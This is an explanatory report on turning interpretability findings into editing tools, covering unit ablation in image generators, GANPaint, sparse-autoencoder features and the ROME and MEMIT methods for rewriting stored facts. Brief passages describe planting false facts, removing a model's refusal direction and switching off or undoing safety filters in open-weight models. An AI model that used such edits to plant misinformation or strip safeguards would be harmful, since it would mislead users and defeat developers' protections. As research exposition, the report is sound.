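# Turning interpretability findings into tools for editing and controlling AI models

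## What it means to find something in a model and to change it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside a trained neural network to learn which parts of it produce which behaviour. Many early results were descriptions, such as finding that one part responds to trees and another to faces. Someone who knows what a part does can also try changing it, and since about 2017 several lines of the research have produced tools for doing so. Researchers have used them to remove trees from generated pictures, to make a language model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, and to strip a painter's style from an image generator. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that as methods for correcting a model's false beliefs become more precise, they also become more useful to someone who wants to plant misinformation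 unnoticed.

### Weights, activations and an unfinished sentence

A neural network is a long calculation involving two kinds of numbers. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input after that. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input on the way to its output. In *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) says that activations represent the data and weights must represent the rules for processing it. Changing an activation therefore affects only one run of the model, while changing a weight affects every later run.

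The calculation happens in layers, each of which computes new activations from the previous layer's. Modern language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, use transformer layers, which have two main parts.

Take the unfinished sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", an example from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. Then every layer adds something to those vectors, twice. The attention part carries information from earlier positions in the sentence to later ones, so that the vector at "downtown" can pick up something the model computed back at "Needle". The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position by itself. It multiplies the vector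 by one matrix of weights, puts the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at any one position changes like this:

new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and "Seattle" gets the highest probability.

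Each part of the model only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the parts contributed, and researchers can study what any single contribution did. Meng and colleagues did this for factual recall. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers, working at the last token of "Space Needle", retrieve what the model has memorised about the building, and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the sentence.

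### Correlation and cause

An interpretability finding is a claim, backed by evidence, that a given part of a network carries a given concept, fact or behaviour. But the evidence for such claims varies widely.

The weaker kind of evidence is a correlation between a unit's activity and a concept. A unit is a single neuron or, in an image network, a channel, which is one small calculation that the network repeats at every location in the picture. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran labelled pictures through image-recognition networks and checked each unit against a large set of visual concepts. If a unit was most active where the trees were, they labelled it "tree". The correlation doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for anything related to trees.

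In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that generates pictures of kitchens. They found that the activity of one unit, unit 314, predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the match was imperfect. The network often drew large windows when unit 314 was inactive, so it can evidently draw them without that unit.

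*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives a deeper reason for caution. An image generator draws its picture from the activations of each layer in turn, so if the picture contains a tree, those activations must contain information about the tree. Similarly, if a language model outputs "Seattle", its last layers must contain information about that answer. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the model may not use it in the form the probe picked up.

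To get from a match to a cause, one has to intervene: change the part, leave everything else alone, and watch the output. In the 2020 paper Bau and colleagues took a generator of church scenes, picked the 20 units that best matched trees, and forced their output to zero. Over 10,000 generated pictures the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed as they were. Now the claim "these units draw trees" has something behind it. (It is still a claim about part of the job, since nearly half the tree pixels survived.)

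They ran a similar test on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. On a balanced test of telling ski resorts from everything else, where guessing scores 50%, the network scored 81.4%. Removing the 20 most important of the 512 units in one layer reduced that to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Random damage would have made the network worse at the other scenes too. Even so, Bau calls this sort of evidence circumstantial in the thesis, because a classifier doesn't show what it perceives once the units are gone, whereas a generator draws the result.

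Barez and colleagues point out that a part of a large language model with a strong causal effect may be only a small piece of the mechanism, because these models tend to process the same information in many places. Causal evidence can also show that a part matters without showing how it works.

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so a unit that responds only to trees is a lucky case. Much recent work therefore looks for a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. To the extent that the model represents a concept this way, the concept is more present when the activations line up more strongly with the pattern. Only some concepts seem to be represented this way.

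### Four ways to change what a model does

Interpretability is only one source of control over a model, and plenty of people change a model's behaviour without knowing anything about its insides.

The simplest method is prompting. To get the example sentence to end in "Paris", one can write before it that the Space Needle has moved to France. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, and the training process determines which weights change.

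The other two methods usually start from a finding. In steering, a researcher collects activations from examples of a wanted behaviour and from examples of its opposite, subtracts the second average from the first, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that drops its advice to go to hospital as soon as the patient objects; the added vector pushes the model to keep giving that advice. In weight editing, a researcher directly calculates a change to particular weights. Meng and colleagues altered one matrix in one layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

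| Method | What it alters | Does the change last? | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Only while the text stays in the input | Anyone who can send text to the model |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, or a small added set, through further training | Yes, in every copy of the new weights, until someone changes them again | Whoever holds the weights, and customers where a company offers fine-tuning as a service |
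| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | Only while someone keeps adding the vector | Whoever runs the model and can reach its activations |
| Editing weights | Weights in one or a few chosen places, by direct calculation | Yes, as with fine-tuning | Whoever holds the weights |

The first two columns of answers follow the comparison in *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026). *From Weights to Activations* treats steering as a way of adapting models in its own right. It recommends changing weights when the new behaviour should be global and permanent, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on context.

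More invasive methods are not necessarily more effective. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report that steering often does worse than a prompt. They attribute this to the fact that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. But a prompt only adds text to the model's input. Barez and colleagues note that models follow their instructions less reliably as conversations get longer, and that an attack that gets around the prompt reaches the unchanged model underneath.

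The last column of the table depends largely on how a developer releases the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, the public mostly gets the first row. If it publishes them (an open-weight model), anyone with suitable hardware gets all four, and the company can't take the weights back. For example, the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came with a filter to block explicit images, but users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, gave this as a reason for erasing unwanted concepts from the weights themselves, and claimed that even users with access to the weights could not get around the erasure.

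Every "yes" in the third column needs a qualification, because a user who has the weights can also train them, which may undo the erasure. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that work on erasure has mostly measured whether the concept disappears and whether other images stay good, and has rarely examined whether the erasure survives later fine-tuning.

The rows also overlap more than the table shows. A typical step in a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and then adds a constant vector b. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a change to both W and b, and steering as a change to b alone. Someone who likes the effect of a fixed steering vector can therefore make it permanent by adding the vector to b and saving the model. Fine-tuning can also be temporary, since some versions leave the original weights frozen and train a small add-on that the user can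 later detach. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) places prompts, activation vectors and weights on a continuum from least to most permanent.

### What a model knows, can do, and is willing to do

Words like "knows," "can" and "willing" describe people, and this report uses them as shorthand when describing models. What a model knows is the information it can reproduce and use, such as the city the Space Needle is in. What it can do is the tasks it completes when someone gets it to make a proper attempt. What it is willing to do is how it responds when asked. Someone who says they have made a model safer may have changed any one of these, and it matters a great deal which one they changed.

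If a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, we learn about its willingness to answer but very little about its ability. Barez and colleagues cite work arguing that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps, and that further training on an unrelated task can accidentally bring back the suppressed behaviour. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which Andy Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations on requests it refused with those on requests it answered. The difference gave a direction, and pushing the activations along or against it strongly changed how often the model refused. Subtracting this direction doesn't teach the model any chemistry, so if it then produces a working recipe, the information was already in the model.

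An edit can also remove a model's knowledge of the chemistry but leave it willing to answer. The model may then answer incorrectly, or correctly if it has a search engine. Barez and colleagues note that a model without some piece of dangerous knowledge may still retrieve it online, so limiting what the model knows does not necessarily limit what the whole system can do.

It is hard to tell a missing ability from a suppressed one by testing behaviour. Success at a task proves that the model has the ability, but failure may mean that the ability is missing, that safety training is suppressing it, or that the tester worded the request badly. This is one reason researchers want to look inside the model.

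### Where the tools came from

Much of the editing work comes from David Bau, who began it as a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators. In 2017 Bau and colleagues matched the units of image-recognition networks to labelled concepts, and between 2018 and 2020 they switched units off and on in networks that generate images. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) moved from activations to weights. It treated a layer as a memory that pairs conditions with consequences and rewrote single entries, so that a generator of horse pictures put hats on its horses from then on. In a blog post of the same title, Bau (2020) compared the earlier work to editing one record in a database and the new work to editing the program. Meng and colleagues applied the memory idea to language models in 2022, with facts as the entries, and credited the 2020 paper for the underlying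 calculation. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues used fine-tuning to erase whole concepts from image generators, and placed their method in the same family of model editing. Bau co-wrote all of these papers, and Antonio Torralba, who supervised his thesis, co-wrote all those up to 2020. This overlap helps explain how quickly an idea about image generators became a method for rewriting facts in GPT. It also makes agreement among these papers weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

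## Finding the units that draw an object, and switching them

To remove trees from pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues first had to identify which of a layer's 512 units were associated with trees, then switch those units off and measure how much of the trees remained. They worked out both steps on image networks, where a person can check the result by looking at it.

### Matching units to concepts

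A unit in an image network produces a grid of numbers, called its activation map, with one number for each location in the picture. The matching step compares this map with a second map that shows where the trees are.

In *Network Dissection*, the 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues got the second map from people. They merged several collections of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and so on, mostly pixel by pixel, and ended up with 1,197 concepts to test. They ran every picture through the network and recorded each unit's activation map. For each unit they found the level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of all locations, and counted it as "on" wherever it was above that level. Activation maps are much coarser than pictures, so they enlarged each map to the picture's size. Then they compared the "on" region with the marked region for every concept, using a score called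 intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose trees cover 1,000 pixels, a unit is active at 800 pixels, and the two regions share 600 pixels. Together they cover 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 600/1,200 = 0.5. Another unit is active at just 60 pixels, all of them tree, and has an IoU of only 60/1,000 = 0.06 because it misses most of the tree pixels.

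The 2017 paper counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but a unit that is on at only 0.5% of locations can't score much higher on a common concept. If sky covered 10% of the pixels, a unit that was on only over sky would score at most about 0.05. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71% of the paper's automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

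In at least one network, single units are better things to label than random mixtures of units, because they match more concepts. Bau and colleagues showed this by applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, and a network that reverses it in the next step classifies pictures exactly as before. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did.

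In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues replaced the human markings with a segmentation network, a second network that labels the pixels of any picture. They used it to examine the scene classifier from the ski-resort test. The units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, along with parts, materials and colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes, although the training labels only named scenes, such as "hangar" and "runway". Its IoU was only 9.0%, but a simple cutoff on its activity distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a separate set of photographs.

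### Measuring what a set of units causes

The segmentation network could also label newly generated pictures. *GAN Dissection* studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. After training, the generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, layer by layer.

To test a set of units U, Bau and colleagues made two altered versions of each picture. For the ablated version, x_a, they forced the units in U to zero at chosen locations. For the inserted version, x_i, they forced the same units to the average value they have where the concept is present. They left everything else in the layer alone and let the later layers finish the picture. The average causal effect of U on a concept c is then:

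δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds the concept and 0 where it doesn't, and E means the average over many pictures and locations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trees appear at 24% of the tested locations with the units forced on and at 3% with them forced off. The effect is 0.24 − 0.03 = 0.21. The paper divides this by the concept's usual share of the picture, so that rare and common objects can be compared. If trees normally cover 7%, the result is 0.21/0.07 = 3. If the units merely correlated with trees, forcing them on or off wouldn't change how much tree appears, and the result would be zero.

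Most objects depend on several units, and there are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test one by one. The researchers gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to force it. They adjusted all the numbers together by gradient descent, the gradual procedure used to train networks, to maximize the causal effect. A penalty on large values kept the set small. They selected the 20 units with the highest values.

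For the scene classifier, Bau and colleagues measured accuracy instead. Zeroing the four most important units for ski resorts, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the network's accuracy at recognising ski resorts by 17.4 points. When they kept the 20 most important units and zeroed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, while accuracy over all scene types fell to 2.1%. The pattern held across the 365 scene types. Removing a type's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, barely better than guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points.

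Overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a unit, because a network can lose one class almost entirely, as it did with ski resorts, and barely score worse. This matters for interpreting earlier work described in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). That work raised doubts about whether units selective for one class matter, because removing them hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units.

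### Glitches, chairs and doors

The first practical use in *GAN Dissection* was repairing generated pictures. Some units were most active in pictures with obvious glitches. A person looked at the ten pictures in which each of the 512 units was most active and picked out 20 bad units, which took about ten minutes. Bau and colleagues then set those 20 units to zero and compared the output with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure on which lower is better. The distance fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for pictures made with 20 random units zeroed.

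That is a big improvement for ten minutes' work, but the distance was computed on pictures that strongly activated the bad units, so the average picture presumably improved less. The exact size is also a bit uncertain. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short record of a talk on the same work, gives a fall from 52.87 to 32.11. An automatic search for bad units matched the human's choices on only 10 of the 20.

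Some objects were easier to remove than others. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units per object removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator learned which objects are optional in each kind of room, since a conference room always has chairs and a bedroom always has a window. If that's right, how hard an object is to remove depends on the training pictures as well as the editing method, and success with one object doesn't reliably predict success with another.

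How easily an object could be added depended on its surroundings. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues took 10,000 generated church scenes and forced the same 20 door units on at every location in turn. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. They almost never appeared in trees or sky. In the 2018 paper, the change from such an edit at layer 4 grew through the following layers, peaked at layer 12, and reached the final layer more strongly near buildings than near trees or sky. So later layers can cancel an edit that doesn't fit its surroundings, though Bau and colleagues said they couldn't yet explain how.

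In the tree experiment, removing the trees unexpectedly revealed walls and windows behind them, as if the generator had already represented parts of the building that the trees would hide.

### From measurement to paintbrush

GANPaint, the demo that came with *GAN Dissection*, is an image editor in which each button ("door", "brick" and so on) corresponds to a set of 20 units. When the user draws, the program forces those units on under the brush, and when the user erases, it forces them to zero. These are the same insertions and ablations as in the causal test, except that the user picks the locations. The generator needs no further training.

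The tool also has the generator's constraints, so a user who paints a door on the sky will typically get nothing. Each stroke changes only the picture on the screen.

Editing real photographs took more work. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020) explains that it is hard to make a GAN reproduce a given photograph exactly, and that the newly drawn pixels often don't fit the rest of the photograph. The solution, as *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (2020) describes it, is to find a list of input numbers that represents the photograph, train the generator a little further on that one image, and then change the generator's activations much as before.

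### Where single units fall short

Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labelled. To see how much it misses, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of those and missed 47. One of the missed units responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which the segmentation network had no label for. The network is also imprecise on objects it does have labels for, with an average IoU of only 23.4%.

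A second problem is that a unit can be polysemantic, meaning that it serves several concepts. The 2017 paper shows one unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues kept only the best-matching label for each unit, so a unit labelled "horse" may well have other functions. Switching it off to remove horses could damage the dogs too.

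Barez and colleagues report that polysemantic neurons are widespread in language models. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of n dimensions representing many more than n features, each as a direction. If there are more directions than neurons, some neurons must take part in several. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of perfectly separate directions also produces polysemantic neurons. The 2017 rotation test did essentially this. The paper also cites work from 2021 in which random directions gave coherent-looking patterns about as often as trained neurons did. That finding fits poorly with the 80% drop, and it's a reason not to assume that single units are special in every network.

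Some of the apparent mixing may come from how researchers count concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, give the example of a neuron that is active for both "lender" and "riverside", which may just be responding to the word "bank" rather than to two unrelated concepts. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found more overlap between different meanings of the same word than between different words with the same meaning. Filtering out this effect made knowledge edits more selective.

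Conversely, one concept can be spread over many units. In a generator of dining rooms, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables. In a generator of living rooms, 65 matched sofas. Switching off 20 units may leave many others still drawing the object, which probably helps explain why nearly half of the tree pixels survived.

### Features in place of units

Because of these problems, much recent work edits something other than single neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any single number that a network's input determines, including the strength of a direction. A popular way to find useful directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

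activation vector ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

The f's are the dictionary entries, called features, and most of the s's are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept even where the neurons don't. *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic.

The closest descendant of GANPaint comes from *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), which Bau also co-authored. The researchers studied SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in a few steps. They trained sparse autoencoders on four blocks of the model, with 5,120 features per block in the main version, and built a painting program that adds or subtracts a feature in the region the user marks. They compare their interventions to those in *GAN Dissection* and note that the older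 method needed segmentation maps to find its units, while theirs learns features without labels.

They also tested whether features make better edits than neurons. They generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a leopard on a rock and a bird on a rock, and moved parts of one picture's activations into the other. In most of the nine kinds of edit, 40 to 640 features did about as well as 12,800 to 204,800 neurons (204,800 is every neuron in the four blocks). Features did better at changing content, colour, material and style, while neurons did better at some object swaps. A simple baseline that moved the raw activations, without a dictionary, was also highly effective, so the advantage of features here is mainly that a person can inspect 40 of them. No method could reliably change a pose.

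The old limits also remain in milder forms. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar program built on 10,240 features of the same model. A language model named the features based on sample pictures, so nobody had to label concepts in advance. But the names for features that track position in the picture were often misleading. No single feature stood for a cat's head, so the program has to bundle separate features for cat eyes, fur around the face and so on before a user can paint with them. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of sparse-autoencoder features in language models still blend several senses of a word.

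Researchers are still adapting the method to image models. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used it to find various recognisable concepts in another popular image generator. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts it to the sequence of denoising steps. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) returns to labelled concepts. Its autoencoder reserves a block of the code for each concept, trains on about 1,500 prompts, and edits Stable Diffusion 3.5's images without changing the model's weights.

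Some recent work still targets single neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, instead of labelled pictures, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on the remaining tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The separation was sharpest for language and much weaker for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%. When they disrupted the language neurons,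 the models started making grammatical mistakes but could still mostly reason.

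## Rewriting a single stored fact

GANPaint edits one picture at a time. Making a generator draw spires instead of domes in every picture requires changing its weights, and a single layer can have more than a million of them. In their 2020 work on rewriting generators, Bau and colleagues calculated the direction and size of the change needed. Two years later, researchers used nearly the same calculation to change a language model's stored location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris.

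### A layer as a memory

Bau and colleagues treat a layer's weight matrix W as a lookup table. At each location in the picture, the earlier layers produce a vector k, the key. The layer multiplies the key by W to get a vector v, the value, which determines the shapes that appear around that location. In one layer they describe, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 2,304. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, tend to have similar keys, so changing the value for one key changes all of those places.

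The idea that a matrix can store pairs like this dates from the early 1970s. Suppose the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Then one can build W by adding up a small matrix for each pair:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each vkᵀ is a full matrix. Multiplying W by k₂ gives exactly v₂, because every other term is zero. But a 512-dimensional space has only 512 directions at right angles to each other. Storing more pairs than that requires keys that overlap, and W can then return only approximately the right value for each. The overlap makes editing difficult because changing the value for one key also changes the values for similar keys.

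The editing program lets a user copy an object from one generated picture, paste it into another, and mark a few similar places where the change should also apply. The program turns this into a key and a new value and updates one layer, which takes about eight seconds. Across 10,000 generated churches, changing domes to spires this way converted 92% of the dome pixels. Fine-tuning all the generator's weights towards the same goal converted 41% and altered the rest of the picture much more (0.36 against 0.02 on a standard measure of visual difference). Using the program to replace domes with trees converted only 49% of the dome pixels.

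They also compared rewriting weights with zeroing units. Their church generator had learned to reproduce the watermarks on stock photos, and 1,000 of its pictures contained 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units that best matched the text removed all the middle ones but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left 4 and started to distort the buildings. Rewriting the weights removed every watermark and changed little else in the pictures.

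*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the method to networks that label photographs. Applying it to a language model first required finding out which layer to treat as the memory and which word's vector to treat as the key.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues answered this with a procedure called causal tracing, which runs the model on the same sentence three times.

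In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. This obscures which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run starts with the same noise, but the researchers restore the clean run's vector at one word and one layer, then measure how much of the probability returns. They repeat this run for every combination of word and layer.

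Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted run. If restoring one vector in the corrupted run raises the probability to 35%, that vector has an indirect effect of 35 − 5 = 30 percentage points, out of a total effect of 60 − 5 = 55.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2019. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 vector on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the sentence in the last layers also had large effects, as expected. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers, when the model has only just processed the name.

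Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They then froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state and restored the vectors again. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, so its earlier effect must have passed through the MLPs above it. Freezing attention made no similar difference. Based on these results, they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject, though later researchers have disputed whether tracing identifies the best place to edit.

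### The update, step by step

Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second of the two weight matrices in one MLP. The key k is the input to that matrix at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. To get the value v, they use gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris". They also penalise any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the building's location but not what kind of thing the model treats it as.

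The remaining step is to find a new matrix W′ that returns v for k and changes the outputs for all other keys as little as possible. If D = W′ − W, the output for an old key kᵢ changes from Wkᵢ to Wkᵢ + Dkᵢ. The goal is to minimise the sum of the squared lengths of Dkᵢ over all the old keys.

This can be done one row at a time. For a row d of D, the sum of squared disturbances is dᵀCd, where

C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + k₃k₃ᵀ + …

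is the second-moment matrix of the old keys. It records how heavily they use each direction. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The row also has to supply what is missing from the answer to the new key, so d · k must equal r, that row's entry in v − Wk. At the minimum under this condition, the slope of the cost, 2Cd, must be a multiple of k. So d must be a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the multiple that makes d · k equal r is r / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Stacking the rows gives the formula:

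W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the gap between the desired answer and the current one. The second bracket sets the direction of the change, and the division scales it so that the new key produces exactly v. The change is called "rank-one" because all its rows are multiples of the same vector. Bau and colleagues had derived the same direction for image generators, but had to find the size of the change by trial and adjustment because their layers included further nonlinear steps. The second matrix of an MLP involves no such steps, so ROME can calculate the whole update at once.

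A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, as it would be if the layer had received the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. The new key is k = (1, 1), and its new value should be v = (1, 3).

- The current answer is Wk = (1, 1), so the gap v − Wk is (0, 2). Only the second row of W has to change.
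- C⁻¹k = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1).
- kᵀC⁻¹k = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
- The change to the second row is 2 × (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (0.4, 1.6).

The second row changes from (0, 1) to (0.4, 2.6), and the first row stays (1, 0). The new key now returns (1, 0.4 + 2.6) = (1, 3), as required.

The edit also changes what the old keys return. The often-used key (1, 0) now returns (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0), a disturbance of 0.4. The rarely used key (0, 1) now returns (0, 2.6) instead of (0, 1), a disturbance of 1.6. Counting the first key four times, the total squared disturbance is 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2. Splitting the change evenly between the two keys would have given 4 + 1 = 5. The formula reduces the total by putting most of the change on the rarely used key, but it can't eliminate the disturbance.

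### Three things to ask of an edit

An edited model that answers "Paris" to one particular sentence may have learned very little. It might still answer "Seattle" when someone words the question differently, or it might now place every landmark in Paris. Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact to catch both failures. It has 21,919 records, each of which replaces a true fact with a false one, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (he was a physicist). The new facts are false so that the model can't have known them already, which also makes a good score a demonstration that one can plant a falsehood. Three measures matter most:

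- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one, on the edited statement.
- **Generalization** is the same share on rewordings of the statement.
- **Specificity** uses related subjects that the edit should leave alone. For Curie, this could be another physicist, such as Robert Millikan. It is the share of these prompts on which the true answer still has a higher probability than the new one.

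Here are the 2022 results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, as percentages. Plain fine-tuning trained one layer on the new statement, and the limited version also capped how much each weight could change.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

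Every method passes on efficacy, so efficacy alone is almost no help in choosing between them. Plain fine-tuning spread the new answer to subjects it should have left alone, and limited fine-tuning mostly failed on rewordings. ROME did well on both and lost less than 3 points of specificity. The gap was larger on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Plain fine-tuning scored 10.3% on specificity, meaning the model got about nine in ten neighbouring facts wrong, while ROME scored 78.9%.

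These measures are fairly lenient, because the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one and may not be what the model would write. So Meng and colleagues also had 15 volunteers compare texts from edited models. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the text from limited fine-tuning when judging which was more consistent with the new fact. But they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, which the automatic measures had not shown.

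An edit also works in only one direction. After it, the model may place the Space Needle in Paris but still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle. The edited model also generates false details to go with the new fact. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine.

### From one fact to ten thousand

Bringing a model up to date requires changing many facts. ROME can be run repeatedly, but on GPT-J its scores held up for about 10 edits and were falling by the 32nd. After 10,000 edits, all three measures were at about 50%, which is chance level.

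Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a method called MEMIT that inserts all the facts together. It differs from ROME in two ways. ROME insists that the new key return exactly the new value. MEMIT treats new and old pairs alike and minimises the total squared error over both, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the main one between the two objectives. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the gaps in their answers, the change is

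D = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the two-dimensional example, this changes the second row to about (0.22, 1.89). The new key returns 2.11 instead of 3, but the disturbances to the old keys shrink to 0.22 and 0.89. A setting in C determines how much weight the old keys get, and therefore how far short the new answers may fall.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector that the last of these layers should output for each subject. Then it edits the layers in order. The first makes a sixth of the required change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on, until the last makes the rest. MEMIT measures the activations again after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

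After 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, MEMIT had 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity, compared with 83.5% specificity for the unedited model. Fine-tuning had slightly higher efficacy, at 99.4%, but its specificity was 46.9% and its output was so repetitive that Meng and colleagues called it a complete generation failure. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, MEMIT scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8% on the same measures. For a handful of edits, ROME's exact rule generalized better than MEMIT.

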